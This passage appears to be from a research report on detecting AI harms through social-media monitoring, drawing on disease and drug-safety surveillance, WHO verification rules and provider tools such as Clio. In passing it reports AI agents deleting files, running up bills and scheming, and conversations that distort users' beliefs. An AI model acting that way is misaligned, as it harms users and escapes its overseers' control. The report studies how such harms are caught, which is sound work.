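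In this example, 106 posts in July described events from earlier months, compared with 38 in June. A fault that first appeared in July cannot have caused those earlier events, so most of that increase probably reflects a greater willingness to post. The weakness of this method is that many posts don't say when the event happened, and a screenshot may not show a date.

**Comparison harms.** The New Zealand researchers could separate publicity from pharmacology because the television bulletins had mentioned only some symptoms. A monitor of AI agents could likewise track a complaint that the news has ignored, such as agents that run up unexpected bills. Dividing one change by the other removes whatever the two have in common:

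**Adjusted change = (July incidents / June incidents) / (July comparison complaints / June comparison complaints)**

If billing complaints had risen from 400 to 560, the adjusted change would be 1.94 / 1.40, or about 1.4. This would also correct for growth in use, provided the same people ran into both problems.

The comparison complaint has to come from the same users but be unaffected by the coverage, and few complaints meet both conditions. Readers who are angry about rogue agents may also be quicker to complain about their bills, and the adjustment would then remove too much. It would also remove too much if a new model both wasted money and deleted files. The Observatory's comparison with negative posts about AI in general has this flaw, because bad news about agents raises both counts. Using several comparison complaints would be safer than using one, since they are unlikely to all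 fail in the same way.

**Models of news-driven posting.** Statisticians can also try to divide a count into its sources:

**Expected posts today = spontaneous posts + posts prompted by news + posts prompted by earlier posts**

The last term makes this a self-exciting model, often called a Hawkes process. If each post prompts n others on average, and each of those prompts n more, the total settles at:

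**Total posts = posts not prompted by another post / (1 − n)**

Suppose 111 people a month would post without seeing anyone else's post. The total is about 158 if n is 0.30 and about 307 if n is 0.64. A change in how often people imitate each other could reproduce the whole July rise with no change in how agents behave. When n is already high, even a small increase in it raises the total a lot.

An analyst estimates the model's terms from the timing of posts and articles. But the timing of news is not random. A bad release causes harm and coverage in the same week, so the analyst may attribute posts to the coverage when the harm would have produced them anyway. To measure the effect of news alone, researchers need coverage that appears for reasons unrelated to what agents did that day.

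The stories of 29 August 2026 come close to this, because the Observatory's July statistics prompted them rather than a new failure. If first-hand posts about agents jumped in the following week, and no major release or incident fell in that week, the jump would roughly show how many posts the publicity added. The Observatory already collects the posts needed for this test. Court verdicts and anniversary articles about old cases could be used the same way, and averaging over many such dates would reduce the effect of any one coincidence.

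### When attention reveals real harm

The extra reports that these corrections adjust for may describe real harms that people would not have posted about without the news coverage. In the invented painkiller example, the rise in reporting propensity made the trend misleading, but it also raised the share of harmed people whom the monitor found from 6% to 15%. Investigators trying to identify the faulty update would have had twice as many real cases to examine.

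Kuran and Sunstein similarly concede that campaigns to publicise a risk can benefit society, for instance by forcing a debate on a problem that officials have neglected.

The French thyroid case is less clear-cut than it looks from the insurance study alone. Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019), in *Levothyrox New and Old Formulations*, reanalysed the manufacturer's trial. The two formulas were equivalent on average, but in more than half of the volunteers they differed by more than regulators allow for the average difference. Normal day-to-day variation could explain much of this, so the result does not prove that the new tablets made anyone ill. It does show how a drug could suit most patients while disturbing some, a possibility that few people would have examined without the public outcry.

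Later news about AI agents suggests that the July count, whatever caused it to rise, greatly understated how often agents misbehave. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes Axios's description of the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, adds from the same report that most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm. The episodes came from a different kind of search, so they cannot confirm the Observatory's individual cases or its trend, but they make it hard to argue that users on X were inventing a problem.

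A burst of coverage is therefore useful for finding cases but not for measuring trends. After a widely read story about a chatbot giving wrong doses, a monitor could loosen its filters, ask people who post for dates and chat logs, and mark those weeks on its charts as not comparable with earlier ones. Discounting the extra posts altogether would be risky, because a news story may be what first leads users to connect their illness with a chatbot.

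## Checking a signal and acting on it

When a monitor detects a rise in posts about wrong painkiller doses, it could mean that a chatbot is making people ill, that a news story has prompted more people to post, or that a prankster wrote the posts. Public health agencies face the same uncertainty after every alarm. They have a routine for resolving it, and a treaty, the International Health Regulations, assigns responsibility for most of the steps.

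### What follows an outbreak alarm

Staff first discard duplicates and clearly irrelevant reports (triage). They then ask local authorities whether the event is real (verification), judge how dangerous it is (risk assessment) and decide what to do (response). Even an investigation or a communication counts as a response in a warning system in Ethiopia described in *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations*.

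Most reports never lead to a risk assessment. According to WHO (2018), its software and staff filtered 500,000 pieces of information to 5,000 signals in a typical month. They investigated 300 events and carried out ten risk assessments.

WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2005) divides the work as follows:

| Step | Who acts | Duty or power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | WHO | Must collect information on events and assess whether they could spread internationally |
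| Verification | The national government | Must answer WHO's request within 24 hours and supply the information it has |
| Risk assessment | The national government, then WHO | The government must notify WHO of a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it; WHO's Director-General decides whether it is one |
| Response | The national government | Controls the measures on its territory; WHO can offer help and make non-binding recommendations |

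WHO may use news and other unofficial reports, but it must try to verify them with the government concerned before acting on them. If the government refuses WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that the 2024 amendments strengthened this from "may" to "should".

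Verification usually produces an answer. WHO (2022) reports that of the 7,321 events WHO recorded between 2001 and 2020, 68% were substantiated, 15% were classed as no outbreak, 7% were discarded because they posed no international risk, and 5% could not be verified. Most of the rest had no designation. These events had already passed triage, so the 68% does not measure the precision of raw alarms. WHO's African office also tends not to record events that turn out to be false, which raises the figure.

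Governments don't always meet the deadline. Those in the Americas received 42 verification requests in 2020. They answered 26 within a day, eight on the second day and four later, and never answered the other four. 2020 was the region's best year for prompt replies, probably because many of the requests concerned covid.

When an AI system causes harm, the company that runs it is in a similar position to a national government during a disease outbreak. It has the best information, it can stop the harm, and it may lose money if the harm becomes public. The main difference is that no outside body has a general right to ask the company whether a signal is real and get an answer within a day.

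### Evidence an outsider can collect

Without that right, an investigator has to start from what users can supply:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshot | What the user claims to have seen | Anyone can edit a web page or generate an image |
| Shared chat link | What the chatbot wrote | May omit the user's custom instructions, and shows nothing after the chat |
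| Interview, with medical or computer records | What the user did and what happened next | Relies partly on memory and on one side's account |
| Reproduction | That the system can behave this way | Answers vary, and the company may have changed the model |
| Company logs | What happened in this conversation and in similar ones | The company controls access |

The table lists evidence roughly from weakest to strongest, though each kind helps answer a different question. Shaffer Shane and colleagues prefer shared links to screenshots as proof because users cannot doctor the links, which also usually show much more of the conversation. But screenshots can capture an agent at work outside a chat window, and they often come with an explanation of what went wrong. Many coding agents also save a log on the user's own computer. An investigator can ask the user for this log without involving the company,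 although the user could have edited it.

Reproduction is easy to misread when it fails. Suppose the painkiller error appears in one of every 1,000 conversations about doses. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

**Chance of reproducing the error = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ**

After 300 attempts, the chance of seeing the wrong dose at least once is only 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. A company that tries the question 20 times and gets a correct answer each time has learned very little. Reproducing the error is more informative, but it proves only that the chatbot can give the wrong dose, not that it gave one to this user.

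### What providers can see

A provider can search all its conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups overlap. AIM's entries for all of 2025 yielded three individual self-harm cases. Outsiders therefore see little of the relevant use, but OpenAI's figures count people at risk, most of whom may have received a good answer.

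OpenAI also acknowledges that because such conversations are so rare, small detection errors could change the estimate substantially. If its detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would miscount 400,000 people a week, a third of the estimate. OpenAI did not publish the detector's precision or recall.

OpenAI also estimated that its update cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic. It gave no starting rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many unsatisfactory replies remained. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a higher figure for weekly users, more than 900 million, but no new estimate of how many are in distress.

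Anthropic has published more about its method. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that analyses conversations without staff having to read them:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. The model writes a title and description for each group.
4. Software drops groups with too few users or conversations, and the model removes any description that still contains private information.
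5. The remaining groups go into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Clio correctly categorised 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, a provider could compare a million conversations from before and after an update for about $500, so cost is not a good reason to leave a signal unchecked.

For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the protections in step 4 and can link the results to accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see these results. One such search found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although none of the individual conversations broke the rules.

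The privacy protections limit what outsiders can detect, because they see only the filtered results. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum group size. With that cutoff, a dosing error that had affected 40 people would not appear in the results. Tamkin and colleagues themselves warn that Clio is unsuitable for finding rare behaviour.

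Anthropic has since used Clio to look for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million Claude conversations for this potential. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, according to The Decoder, and one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort actions. Sharma and colleagues measured potential because they could seldom observe the outcome, but they found some users who had sent messages written by Claude and regretted it.

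They found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms received a higher share of positive user ratings than average. People who like a conversation are unlikely to complain about it on Reddit, so a monitor built on complaints would probably miss much of this harm.

In 2026 Anthropic also let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, each design a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. METR's sample spanned the release of a new model so that it could compare use before and after. An investigator of the painkiller error would need the same kind of comparison. But Anthropic ran the analysis and reviewed every group of results before releasing it, so the arrangement is closer to a government answering WHO's questions than to an inspection.

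### Judging whether the chatbot caused the harm

Even a complete log leaves open whether the advice caused the injury. Drug safety reviewers answer a similar question about single patients with the WHO-UMC system, named after WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. It has six categories:

| Category | Main criteria |
| --- | --- |
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, improvement when the drug stops, and a specific, recognised effect; the effect returns on a repeat dose, if a test is necessary |
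| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, and improvement when the drug stops |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another illness or drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | Reviewers need more data and expect to get it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

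In a hypothetical case, a 62-year-old woman with back pain asks a chatbot how many tablets of a drug she can take, follows its advice for two days and falls ill. A blood test shows too much of the drug, and she recovers after she stops taking it. The link between the drug and her illness is at least probable.

The link between the chatbot and the overdose needs its own assessment. She might have misread the packet, taken a cold remedy containing the same drug, or taken extra tablets because the pain was bad. Applying the drug categories to this link takes some stretching, but the judgement might change with the evidence like this:

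| Evidence | Chatbot's role in the overdose |
| --- | --- |
| An anonymous post whose author does not reply | Unassessable |
| The same post, and the author has promised to send the chat | Conditional |
| An undated screenshot of the wrong dose | Possible |
| A dated log, and an interview that makes the other explanations unlikely | Probable |
| A log showing that she was already taking the higher dose before she asked | Unlikely |

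The link between a chatbot's advice and a patient's illness probably can't be rated "certain." Repeating a drug dose can show whether the patient reacts the same way, but asking the chatbot again only shows whether it repeats the advice. Testing the advice's effect on the patient would mean asking her to follow it a second time, which nobody should do. Confidence that the chatbot caused the illness can be no higher than confidence in the less certain of two steps: that the chatbot gave the advice, and that following it made her ill.

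The same approach gives more certain results for some harms than for others. If an agent's log contains the command that erased a folder, the main question left is what the user had asked for. In a suicide, an earlier illness or crisis could nearly always explain the death too, so even a disturbing chat log often supports only a "possible" link. That can still be enough to act on, just as drug regulators do not wait for a certain case when many possible ones point the same way.

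### Hoaxes and unverified claims

All of this assumes that somebody was harmed. In January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claiming to be an engineer at a food delivery company wrote that its software gave drivers a "desperation score" and hid better-paid orders from those who seemed most desperate. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot got more than 36 million views on X.

Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how the journalist Casey Newton exposed it. The user sent Newton a photograph of an Uber Eats badge and an 18-page technical document, which at first convinced him. Three checks then went badly for the supposed whistleblower:

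- Google's Gemini found a hidden watermark in the badge photograph, which showed that Google's own AI tools had generated or edited it.
- A former ride-sharing engineer pointed out mistakes in the document and said companies do not write down such plans in this way.
- When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user ended the conversation and later deleted the account.

Newton notes that he would once have trusted the document because faking it would have taken so long. A language model can now produce one like it in minutes, so length and technical detail are much weaker evidence that a document is genuine.

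Software for detecting AI-written text was less helpful. The Verge (2026) ran the post through several detectors and chatbots. Five classified it as probably AI-generated, two classified it as human-written, and ChatGPT gave no definite answer. Even a confident result would not have shown whether the post was true, since a real victim may use a chatbot to help write one. The watermark check is also limited, because it detects only images from tools that add the watermark.

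AIM can turn an unverified post into an incident without any of these checks. On 9 July 2026 it added an entry titled "AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs at Software Company". The source was a viral Reddit post about an unnamed firm that had supposedly dismissed over 90% of its developers and kept eight. The AI-generated explanation on the OECD page describes the information as "unverified and anonymous" but still classifies the event as an incident. The layoffs may have happened, but WHO would keep such a report "under verification", and AIM could add a similar label without deleting any entries.

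A manufacturer could also flood social media with fake complaints about a competitor. The Medical Republic's *AI scanning the socials for adverse effects* raises this worry about Waldo, the tool that searches Reddit for cannabis harms. A false signal may require only a few posts. Suppose a chatbot attracts 600 complaints a month, seven of them about wrong doses, about the same share as for its rivals in the earlier drug-safety calculation. Eight fake posts about wrong doses would raise its proportional reporting ratio from 1.0 to 2.1 and meet all three of the usual screening criteria.

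Investigators can look for signs of faked complaints, such as new accounts, bursts of posts and repeated phrases, though language models make it easy to vary the wording. Asking for a shared chat link is a better test, because a faker would first have to get the chatbot to make the error. The provider can run the strongest check, since it can see whether the complaints match real conversations.

### Privacy and access to posts

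Checking a post often means contacting its author, who may be in distress. In the Loss of Control Observatory, Shaffer Shane and colleagues avoid much of this problem by collecting posts whose authors want to draw attention to an AI system's behaviour, removing usernames and user IDs, and using only language models that do not keep the posts for training.

That reasoning applies better to a programmer complaining about a deleted drive than to someone describing suicidal thoughts in a support forum. The second person also posted in public, but probably for people in the same situation. Removing the username does little to protect them if a report quotes the post, because anyone can find the original by searching for the quoted words. Paraphrasing is safer, and a monitor should ask the person before quoting or passing on a personal story.

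Anonymity also conflicts with verification. Monitors who have discarded a username cannot ask the user for the chat log or help if the user seems to be in immediate danger. Anthropic has procedures for assessing suicide risk when a third party refers a user to it, but a referral is of little use if nobody can identify the user. One compromise is to keep usernames in a separate file that only trained reviewers can open, and to delete them after a few weeks.

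Platforms decide who can do this work on a large scale. In 2023, Reddit started charging for heavy use of its data, and Twitter ended free access for academics. Google has paid Reddit for data since 2024, so the Google team that sorted 5.7 million posts may have had access that an independent group would struggle to get. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers get data from the largest platforms, but only to study systemic risks in the EU. Applying for access for a single study is also poorly suited to monitoring that needs new posts every day.

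### Who could act on a signal today

Suppose a monitor has found 15 credible posts about the painkiller error and two authors have supplied chat links. It could send them to any of these:

| Recipient | What it can do | Must it respond to an outside signal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider | Search its logs, correct or withdraw the model | No general duty to reply |
| EU market surveillance authorities | Investigate AI systems under the AI Act | Must take complaints into account, with no deadline for an answer |
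| The EU's AI Office | Demand information from providers of general-purpose models | No; even a formal alert from its scientific panel only permits it to act |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receive reports of critical safety incidents | Must review developers' reports, but may choose whether to review the public's |
| The UK's AI Security Institute | Test models and raise concerns with companies | No, and it cannot compel a company to answer |
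| The US Federal Trade Commission | Investigate unfair or deceptive business practices | No; it does not resolve individual complaints |

Monitors should alert the provider first, because only it can quickly count the affected users and undo the update. Sending a copy of the alert to a regulator creates a dated record, which could matter because the legal deadlines for reporting start when the provider becomes aware of an incident.

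None of these bodies collects signals about every company's systems and asks each company to verify them, as WHO does with governments. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that nobody was even monitoring scheming across all models. A government could fill part of the gap by copying the 24-hour rule. An institute would send a provider a short description of a suspected harm, and the provider would have to acknowledge it within a day and then report how many similar conversations it had found. Like WHO, the institute could not punish a failure to reply. But WHO can tell other governments about the risk, and the institute could similarly publish a list of unanswered requests.

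### False alarms and missed harms

How sure anyone needs to be depends on what they plan to do. Let p be the probability that the signal is real, C the cost of acting if it is false, and L the net harm that acting prevents if it is true. Acting is worthwhile when:

**p > C / (C + L)**

With invented costs for the painkiller error:

| Action | C | L | Act if p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The provider searches its logs | $2,000 | $200,000 | 1% |
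| A regulator warns the public | $100,000 | $300,000 | 25% |
| The provider withdraws the update | $900,000 | $600,000 | 60% |

The European tool epitweetr had a precision of 3% before staff checked its alerts and 75% among those they investigated. If alerts about AI harms were equally accurate, an unchecked one would justify searching the logs but not warning the public. A provider will tend to demand stronger evidence than its users would before withdrawing an update, because it bears most of the cost of withdrawal while they bear most of the harm if the update stays.

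False alarms have consequences beyond the time spent investigating them. The delivery hoax took up several reporters' time, and the chief executive of DoorDash publicly condemned the alleged practice, although the post had not named the company (Fortune, 2026). A warning about a chatbot could also frighten people away from accurate advice, or lead some to report symptoms that the chatbot did not cause, as happened with the thyroid tablets.

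Waiting also allows more harm. If the error harms 20 people a day, a week of verification means 140 more cases. The provider could reduce that number with a temporary measure that does little damage if the signal proves false, such as making the chatbot tell users to check the dose on the packet while staff search the logs.

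## How early and how accurate these systems have been in public health

Weighing false alarms against delay requires figures for how often signals are right and how early they arrive. Public health has some, because researchers can compare a monitor's alerts with official records of outbreaks and drug warnings. Their results range from almost no early warning to an apparent lead of several years, partly because they measured different things. Gajewski and colleagues reviewed 20 evaluations of internet-based monitors and found that researchers had assessed timeliness for 10 of the 11 systems, but data quality and validity for only four. Half the evaluations gave no systematic figures.

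### Seasonal flu in 24 countries

The broadest test, *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022), covered the news monitors HealthMap and EIOS. It compared the number of flu reports in each system with weekly counts of laboratory-confirmed flu from FluNet, a WHO database. The HealthMap data ran from January 2013 to July 2019, and the EIOS data from November 2017 to December 2019.

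FluNet doesn't consistently mark when an epidemic begins, so the researchers applied change point analysis to both the laboratory counts and the news counts. This method divides a series into blocks and estimates, for each week, the probability that the average level shifted. The first upward shift marks the start of an outbreak, and the last downward shift marks its end.

They then calculated two kinds of recall. Ordinary sensitivity is the share of outbreaks that the news counts picked up at any point. Timely sensitivity is the share for which the news counts started to rise within two weeks of the laboratory counts, before or after. A rise two weeks late still qualifies because official flu figures usually take longer than that to arrive. A rise more than two weeks early is excluded because the news reports were probably about something else. If an outbreak lasts from week 10 to week 20,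 a rise in news reports that starts in week 11 counts towards both measures, while one that starts in week 16 counts only towards ordinary sensitivity.

The two systems detected 175 of 238 outbreaks (73.5%), but only 22 (9.2%) in time. To count as in time, an alert had to fall within a five-week window, which is 9.6% of a year. In a country with one flu season, a single alert raised in a random week each year would therefore be in time about as often. In 15 of the 24 countries, EIOS typically raised its alert when the outbreak was more than half over.

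Results varied widely between countries. HealthMap detected every US outbreak, with an average of 94% of the outbreak still to come. In India, where flu has no clear season, it detected 55% of outbreaks, with half the outbreak still to come. Both systems generally did best in rich countries. HealthMap detected outbreaks earlier in countries where it had collected more reports, and EIOS detected them earlier in countries further from the equator, where flu is more seasonal. But the country characteristics that Ganser and colleagues examined explained only 14% to 59% of the variation, depending on the measure.

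HealthMap did not search in the official language of 12 of the countries and collected few reports there, but language did not significantly predict performance, as the researchers had expected it would. Bulgaria, one of the 12, tied with Britain and the United States for HealthMap's best result for timely detection, two outbreaks out of seven. These numbers are too small to rank the countries reliably.

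The test probably understates what these systems can do. Seasonal flu comes every year, so its arrival is hardly newsworthy, and many of its keywords also apply to the common cold. The test also only counted articles, whereas health agencies have staff who read them. In one respect, though, the test favored the systems, because the software had the whole series available when it looked for shifts. A live monitor would have to decide without data from later weeks.

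### Why bird flu gave a different answer

Ganser and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier evaluation by Barboza and colleagues, which found that HealthMap detected H5N1 bird flu outbreaks an average of 12 days before the official standard. Barboza and colleagues also simulated a system that combined six sources.

| Test | Outbreaks detected | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthMap, bird flu | 43% | 12% |
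| Six sources combined, bird flu | 93% | 7% |
| HealthMap, seasonal flu | 75% | 66% |
| EIOS, seasonal flu | 73% | 60% |

The bird flu study started from the first report of an outbreak, while the seasonal flu study looked for a rise in the number of articles. A health agency has reason to follow up on a single article about a human case of bird flu, but not on a single article about flu in January. Precision probably looks better for seasonal flu because an epidemic lasts for months, so even a badly timed alert has a good chance of overlapping with one.

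The same choice arises with AI. For a rare and striking harm, such as an agent that empties someone's bank account, a monitor should treat a single credible report as a signal. Counts are more useful for common complaints, but the flu results suggest they may not rise until the problem is well under way. Combining more sources would find more cases, but at a precision of 7%, staff would have to reject about 13 alerts for each real one.

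### South Korea's daily screening

South Korea's disease control agency used EIOS as its designers intended, with eight trained staff reading what the software collected. Between June and October 2023, according to Kim and colleagues, the staff narrowed 99,945 articles to 2,844 signals, checked each signal against other sources, and settled on 425 events that might threaten the country. The team then looked up which of these events WHO had also listed, on a restricted site for governments or in its public outbreak news.

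| Outcome | Events |
| --- | --- |
| Korean staff recorded the event before WHO listed it | 8 |
| Korean staff first learned of it from WHO's site | 7 |
| WHO listed it, but Korean staff did not record it as an event | 5 |

The agency was ahead of WHO by an average of 20 days for the eight early events. Its lead ranged from five days for bird flu in China to 41 days for dengue in Chad, and was 16 days for Nipah virus in India.

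The 20-day average covers only the events that the agency caught early. The agency was early for 40% of the 20 events, and counting the other 12 as having no lead lowers the average to about eight days. Treating the last five as misses may be too harsh, because Kim and colleagues think that the agency and WHO apply different standards for what to list. Six of the seven events that staff learned about from WHO involved bird or animal flu viruses. A laboratory has to identify such a virus, so newspapers may have had little to report before the official notice.

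Even this denominator omits outbreaks that neither the agency nor WHO listed, and including them would lower the agency's recall by an unknown amount. Precision is also unknown, because 410 of the 425 events matched nothing on WHO's lists for the period. Some of these were updates on outbreaks already in the database, and others may have been real outbreaks too small for WHO to list.

The date of a WHO listing is also a late baseline, because a government may have known about an outbreak for weeks by then. EIOS collects government websites as well as news, so some of the eight signals may have started as official announcements. Much of the gain was probably time saved on international reporting, as it was for the bird flu monitors PADI-web and HealthMap. The earlier signals were still useful to officials in Seoul, who would otherwise have had to wait for WHO.

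### The first signs of covid

Covid is the hardest test of these systems because nobody had a name for the disease when it appeared. Researchers have since found several possible traces of it from before the Wuhan health authorities announced an outbreak on 31 December 2019.

| Date | Possible signal | When somebody noticed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 November | A Wuhan newspaper reports that a helicopter has brought in a patient with severe pneumonia of unknown cause | In a later study |
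| 15 December | "Feidian", a Chinese word for SARS, becomes more common on WeChat | In a later study |
| 26 December | A web page appears with a headline about a suspected novel coronavirus sample | In a later study |
| 30 December | ProMED reports a Chinese online item about the pneumonia | At the time |
| 31 December | HealthMap and PADI-web find their first articles | At the time |

The WeChat result looks the most promising. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Using WeChat, a Chinese Social Media App, for Early Detection*, plotted how often terms such as "Feidian" (SARS), "cough" and "coronavirus" appeared on China's largest social media app. They suggest that doctors who saw unusual pneumonia cases remembered the 2003 SARS epidemic and mentioned it to each other. Between five and 11 of the patients later confirmed to have covid had fallen ill by 15 December, so a call to Wuhan's hospitals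 that week might have found them.

But the study does not show that the data would have triggered an alarm at the time. Wang and colleagues set no threshold and ran no statistical test. They already knew when the outbreak had begun when they looked at more than a dozen terms. Several terms besides "Feidian" jumped in the weeks before the announcement, including "SARS" on 1 December and "diarrhea", so an analyst at the time would have had to guess which jump mattered. WeChat provides only the latest 90 days of data, so nobody can check how often "Feidian" rises for no medical reason. On Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, searches from the province around Wuhan didn't rise until 30 December.

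The number of news reports gave no warning of covid. In *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China*, Kpozehouen, Chen and colleagues (2020) searched Chinese reports with EpiWatch, an Australian monitor. They found 11 reports of pneumonia from October to December 2019, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018. They suspect censorship, partly because the link to the 26 December item no longer works, although a dead link is weak evidence. The helicopter patient may not have had covid, and one unexplained case of pneumonia would have justified little more than a request for test results.

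The signals that people did notice gained a day at most. Valentin and colleagues, in their study of covid's emergence, attribute ProMED's lead to its network of local experts, since the two automated systems found nothing until the day of the announcement. Canada's government monitor, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), picked up the story at 10:30 pm Ottawa time on 30 December, when it was already 11:30 am on the 31st in Wuhan.

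PADI-web's success was partly luck. It searches for animal diseases, and 45% of the covid articles it collected up to late January came from searches for another specific disease. Many of these articles compared the new illness with bird flu or reported that doctors had ruled bird flu out. A monitor for AI harms might similarly catch a new problem through searches for old ones, if journalists compare them. The terms for the disease also changed quickly. Before scientists identified the virus, 58% of the terms used in these articles were variations on "pneumonia" and 29% were words such as "mystery". "Coronavirus" soon became the dominant term, so a search that worked in the first week would have missed much of the later coverage.

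### What officials did with a day's warning

Canada's response to GPHIN's signal is unusually well documented and includes decisions that followed from a monitor's output, which Gajewski and colleagues could not find in any of their 20 evaluations. The External Review Panel's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021) describes the sequence. GPHIN's staff put the outbreak in their daily report on 31 December and sent a special report to managers on 1 January. The head of the public health agency told the health minister's office that day, and the chief public health officer told provincial medical officers on 2 January. The agency asked WHO for more information on 3 January. The panel found no evidence that GPHIN could have spotted the outbreak sooner.

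GPHIN sent its foreign subscribers no "Alerts" about covid. These emails, which each link to a single article, are all that foreign subscribers receive from GPHIN. It issued only one in 2019. Managers had at some point told staff to pause the Alerts, though the panel found no written record of who decided this or why. Some senior officials had worried that other countries would read an Alert as the Canadian government's official position. Officials could have the same worry about a government system for monitoring AI harms whenever a signal names a company.

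The time that ProMED and GPHIN gained was small compared with the delay that followed. Medical Xpress' *Ten key moments in WHO's COVID-19 response* (2021) reports that WHO said on 21 January that there was evidence of human-to-human transmission. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a month after ProMED's report. UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021) reports that an independent panel reviewing the international response concluded that countries had missed early chances to apply basic public health measures. Its co-chair, Helen Clark, said that detection may have been fast by the standards of earlier new diseases, but that viruses spread within hours. Two more weeks of warning could have saved many lives, but only if governments had been willing to act on a less certain signal than the one they responded to slowly in January.

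Monitoring was easier once people knew what to look for. *Using open-source intelligence to identify early signals of COVID-19 in Indonesia* (Thamtono, Moa and MacIntyre, 2021) found that reports of unexplained pneumonia in Indonesia began to rise in late January 2020. Thirty of the unexplained cases came before 2 March, when the country confirmed its first covid cases. They may or may not have been covid, but by February a health ministry had good reason to test such patients.

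### Drug side effects on Twitter and Facebook

Drug safety is the closest parallel to watching many AI products for many harms. Its largest test of social media monitoring came from WEB-RADR, a European research project. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) used millions of Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs from March 2012 to March 2015. Software extracted the drug and the side effect from each post. The team then ran the usual drug safety statistics, including the proportional reporting ratio, on the posts and on VigiBase, WHO's database of individual side effect reports.

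They checked the results against two lists of real problems, one of 200 safety signals that experts had validated and one of 62 changes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had made to drug labels. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a real problem scores higher than a drug and side effect with no known link. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

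| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area under the curve, 200 safety signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Area under the curve, 62 label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Safety signals detected early, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes detected early, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

The social media scores were no better than chance at separating real links from false ones. Such a method will flag some real links early by luck, so the 31 early detections are weaker evidence than they seem. VigiBase did better but not well, and the comparison may favor it because drug safety experts often first find problems through reports like those it contains. Caster and colleagues concluded that broad searches of Twitter and Facebook perform poorly and should not take resources away from other drug safety work.

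*The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a later review of 60 studies, argues that WEB-RADR's conclusion is severely weakened by its software, which recognised side effects mainly by matching text against fixed terms, a very basic method even then. Such a method finds "insomnia" but can miss "this stuff had me staring at the ceiling until four". The criticism is reasonable, and current language models read such posts far better. However, they still cannot detect side effects that nobody posts about, and people would still post more about a drug that is in the news. Rerunning the test on the same 75 drugs with a current model would show how much of the failure was due to the software.

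Narrower searches have produced better results. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings* reviews 14 studies that looked for signs of a drug's dangers before regulators added warnings or withdrew it. Most found them, between three months and nine years ahead. Most of the successful studies used specialised health forums, where more posts describe patients' own experiences and fewer are irrelevant. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because somebody has probably complained online about almost every drug, so a study that starts with drugs already known to be dangerous will tend to find early complaints. To count as a warning, those complaints must also stand out from the ones about safe drugs, a test that WEB-RADR's method failed.

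Specialised forums also have blind spots. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared posts on the patient review site AskaPatient with reports to the FDA. For the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, the people posting were on average ten years younger than those in the FDA reports. On the site, 2.5% of the pain cases were serious, compared with 38.2% of those reported to the FDA. The site had 998 posts about the drug in 14 years, or about six a month, so an alarm rule would have very little data.

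Waldo, the later tool that searched cannabis forums, narrowed the task to one product and reached a precision of 86% in a sample of its flagged posts. But its developers did not measure whether it detected problems before any official warning. Narrow studies like this one also differ from WEB-RADR in their software and sources, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from narrowing the task.

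### Which of these conditions AI harms meet

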